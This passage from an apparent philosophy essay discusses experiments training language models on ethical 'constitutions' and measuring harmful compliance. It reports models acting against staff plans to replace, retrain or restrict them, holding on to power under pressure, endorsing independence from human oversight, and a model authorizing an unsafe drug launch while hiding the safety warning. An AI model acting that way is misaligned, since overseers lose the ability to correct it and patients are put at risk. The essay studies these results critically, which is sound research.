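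The training examples began as requests for harmful help and the model's answers to them. A larger model criticized each answer using one constitution and rewrote it, usually as a refusal with reasons. Each final model learned from 500 of these rewritten answers and 500 examples of ordinary helpfulness. For some models, the harmful requests were a broad mixture. For others, they were only about harassment or only about illegal acts.

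The researchers then gave the models 240 requests for harmful help from HarmBench, a standard set. Before safety training, the model gave a harmful answer 92.1% of the time. The table shows the percentage after it.

| Constitution | Trained on a broad mixture | Trained only on harassment | Trained only on illegal acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 |
| Kantian | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 |
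| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 |

Good behaviour did spread from one kind of request to another. The Kantian model that learned only from illegal requests had seen no examples about misinformation, but its harmful answers to misinformation requests fell from 90.7% to 15.2%. This result is about conduct, but of a limited kind, since the model only had to refuse to write something.

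The experiment supports a link between one kind of good conduct and another, but it is less favourable to Railton's hypothesis, which links morality to general ability. The model's pretraining was complete before the safety training began, and whatever it had learned about ethics didn't stop it from helping with nine harmful requests out of ten. Safety training on 500 examples then changed its conduct almost completely. If so little training can add a sensitivity to harm, a similar amount might remove it, as Betley and colleagues' result suggests. However, the main tests didn't measure whether the model became better or worse at anything else, and a small model may not have the kind of intelligence Railton had in mind.

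Del Pinal and colleagues also asked the models whether they would endorse various moral statements. Before its safety training, the model sided with virtue ethics on 93 of 100 items, such as a statement about striving for honesty, courage and compassion. The same model gave harmful answers 92.1% of the time, so the moral views it endorsed were no guide to its conduct.

After training, the models' stated views moved toward their constitutions, though unevenly. The original model agreed with Kantian ethics on 63% of the relevant items. The Kantian model trained only on harassment requests agreed on 96%, while the consequentialist model trained on the broad mixture agreed on 13%. The Kantian model trained on the broad mixture stayed at 63%, but its agreement with utilitarian items fell from 61% to 16%. So a few hundred refusals can teach a model to express Kantian views on questions the refusals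 didn't cover.

### A constitution for a virtuous agent

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) put some of these constitutions to a harder test in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*. Their virtuous constitution tells the model to judge every instruction for itself, resist being shaped by rewards, and refuse a shutdown meant to humiliate it. Their subordinate constitution, based on Aristotle's account of the "natural slave", tells the model not to deliberate about ultimate ends. The experiment therefore compares models that have learned to talk about judging their ends with models that have learned to leave that judgment to other people.

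Besides Mistral-7B, they used two larger models, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral-Large. For each of the larger models they also trained a "helpful-only" version, which had no constitution, as a control. They ran four main tests on both:

- **Statements:** The researchers asked whether the model would endorse 779 statements about matters such as gaining power, avoiding human oversight and improving itself.
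- **Decisions about itself:** The model worked as an assistant in a fictional organization and learned from emails that staff planned to replace it, change its goals or restrict it. The score is how often it acted against the decision.
- **Harmful requests:** These came from HarmBench.
- **Harmful orders:** An employer told the model to authorize something that the company's own expert had called unlawful or unsafe. The score is how often it did so.

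The first test measures what models say about themselves, and the other three measure conduct. All the figures below are percentages.

| Test | Model | Helpful-only | Virtuous | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | Qwen | 49.8 | 49.7 | 29.1 |
| | Mistral-Large | 60.3 | 51.1 | 35.6 |
| Decisions about itself | Qwen | 54.3 | 51.2 | 29.3 |
| | Mistral-Large | 51.6 | 42.5 | 20.2 |
| Harmful requests | Qwen | 11.1 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
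| | Mistral-Large | 35.0 | 14.0 | 20.7 |
| Harmful orders | Qwen | 17.5 | 8.5 | 63.0 |
| | Mistral-Large | 78.2 | 63.3 | 82.9 |

The virtuous models were better than the subordinate ones at refusing to do harm, and with Qwen the difference on harmful orders was very large. But they were also more likely to oppose decisions about themselves. Del Pinal and colleagues see a trade-off, because acting on its own judgement makes an agent hard both to misuse and to control.

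The title of their paper overstates these results. They use "existential risk" to mean dispositions that would make a very powerful AI more autonomous and better able to control people, and they say that such an AI might still let humanity flourish. Some of the dispositions that count towards the risk score are mild, such as wishing to be more creative or more intelligent, and the virtuous Qwen model gave the risky answer to 90% of the statements about creativity. It scored 28.3% on acquiring power and the subordinate model scored 23.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was much larger on independence from human oversight, at 43.3% against 10%.

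The helpful-only control models weaken the claim further. They acted against decisions about themselves slightly more often than the virtuous models did, so the virtuous constitution mostly failed to produce the deference that the subordinate one did. In four of the five kinds of scenario, a model only had to object to count as acting against the decision, and objecting isn't usually a threat.

Two other results fit the title better. In one, another AI played a colleague who pressed the Qwen models over several messages to give up some power or resource. On a scale from 1 to 10 for how firmly they held on to it, the virtuous model averaged 5.95, the helpful-only model 4.83 and the subordinate model 3.85. The other result came from a version of Mistral-7B that had already had ordinary safety training. Further training on virtuous examples raised its rate of risky answers to the statements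 from 32.3% to 52.9%, while training on subordinate examples lowered it to 14.6%. But when a judge with different instructions classified the same answers, the virtuous examples raised the rate only from 45.8% to 54.8%, and further ordinary safety training raised it to 51.1%.

The results are mixed for the Kantian challenge. A machine that never questions its ends may do terrible things on its owner's orders, while one that does question them may refuse such orders but may also refuse to let people correct it. So even if intelligence brought moral competence with it, people would still have to worry about how a morally competent machine would treat them when it disagreed with them. Mulgan had a similar worry about superintelligences that agreed with one another.

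### What the models already knew

The best support for part of Railton's hypothesis comes from how Del Pinal and colleagues made their training examples. Qwen and Mistral-Large each answered the harmful requests, then criticized and rewrote their own answers. To do this, a model must already be able to tell what is wrong with its own answer.

The researchers also trained a version of Qwen with a single instruction, such as "Be virtuous", in place of the constitution's ten articles, so it had to supply the content itself. It carried out 8.7% of the harmful orders, compared with 8.5% for the model with the full constitution. General training on human writing had evidently given it a fairly detailed idea of virtue. This is evidence of moral knowledge, and it makes it hard to believe that a much more capable language model would have none.

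Conduct varied far more. Without a constitution, Qwen carried out 17.5% of the harmful orders and Mistral-Large carried out 78.2%. Qwen is smaller but newer, so it may be the more intelligent model and behave better for that reason, as a supporter of Railton might suggest. But the two companies built their models differently, and any of those differences might explain the gap instead. A better comparison would use models of several sizes from one company with the same training.

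One of the orders concerned a new drug. The company's chief medical officer had warned that about 3% of patients might have a serious reaction, and she wanted another study before the launch. An executive told the model to authorize the shipment anyway and to leave her analysis out of the materials for doctors. Del Pinal and colleagues print one response by the virtuous Qwen model in full. In its private notes, the model wrote "This creates an ethical dilemma" and observed that patients could be harmed. It then decided that its main role was to help the executive, authorized the shipment and left out the analysis.

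The model showed some moral knowledge in its notes, where it identified who might get hurt and why, but it still acted badly. A strict internalist might deny that it sincerely judged the launch to be wrong, but the patients would be in the same danger either way. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident also recognized that they were doing something unintended and carried on.

### Talk about ends and reflective agency

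A reflective agent questions its ends and acts on the answer. A language model can easily produce text that looks like this questioning, because people have written a great deal about whether their lives and projects are worthwhile. The instructions in the drug scenario also told the model to consider what it valued most, so it was following them when it wrote about a dilemma. Its notes may not describe what produced its decision.

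The constitutional experiments give another reason for caution. The researchers trained two versions of the same small model, one that agreed with Kantian ethics on 96% of items and one that agreed on 13%. Each version learned its answers from examples that someone else had chosen, not by comparing the theories and finding one more convincing. A Kantian may fairly reply that children also learn moral language from other people, and that this doesn't make their later reflection a sham. But an adult can use what she has learned to criticize her upbringing, and an endorsement rate isn't evidence that a model can do the same.

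A better test would check whether the answer affects what the model does. Researchers could give a model a long task, expose it to a strong argument that the task isn't worth doing, and see whether it changes its plans. They would need to repeat the test with equally fluent but bad arguments, since a model that abandoned its goal whenever someone criticized it would only be easy to persuade. Even a model that passed might have learned to behave this way without reflecting in Korsgaard's sense, but the test would at least measure its conduct.

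Bad conduct also doesn't show that these systems can't reflect. People often reflect seriously, reach the right answer and then do the wrong thing, as when someone breaks a promise to stop drinking. The researchers gave the virtuous Qwen model the same emails 240 times, and it authorized the drug in 48.3% of the trials. The model seems capable of acting on patients' behalf, but doing so only about half the time in an identical situation suggests that it has no settled commitment to them.

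These are also fairly small systems, which the researchers changed with at most a few thousand examples. Railton's hypothesis is about the full development of both capacities, so a failure in these systems doesn't refute it. His claim that moral sensitivity would be hard to remove is easier to test. Researchers could train a highly capable model to ignore other people's interests, then measure how much worse it became at physics, programming and long-term planning. A large loss would be good evidence for Railton. If the model lost almost none of these abilities, its good conduct would depend on the people who trained it and on whether anyone later trained it differently.
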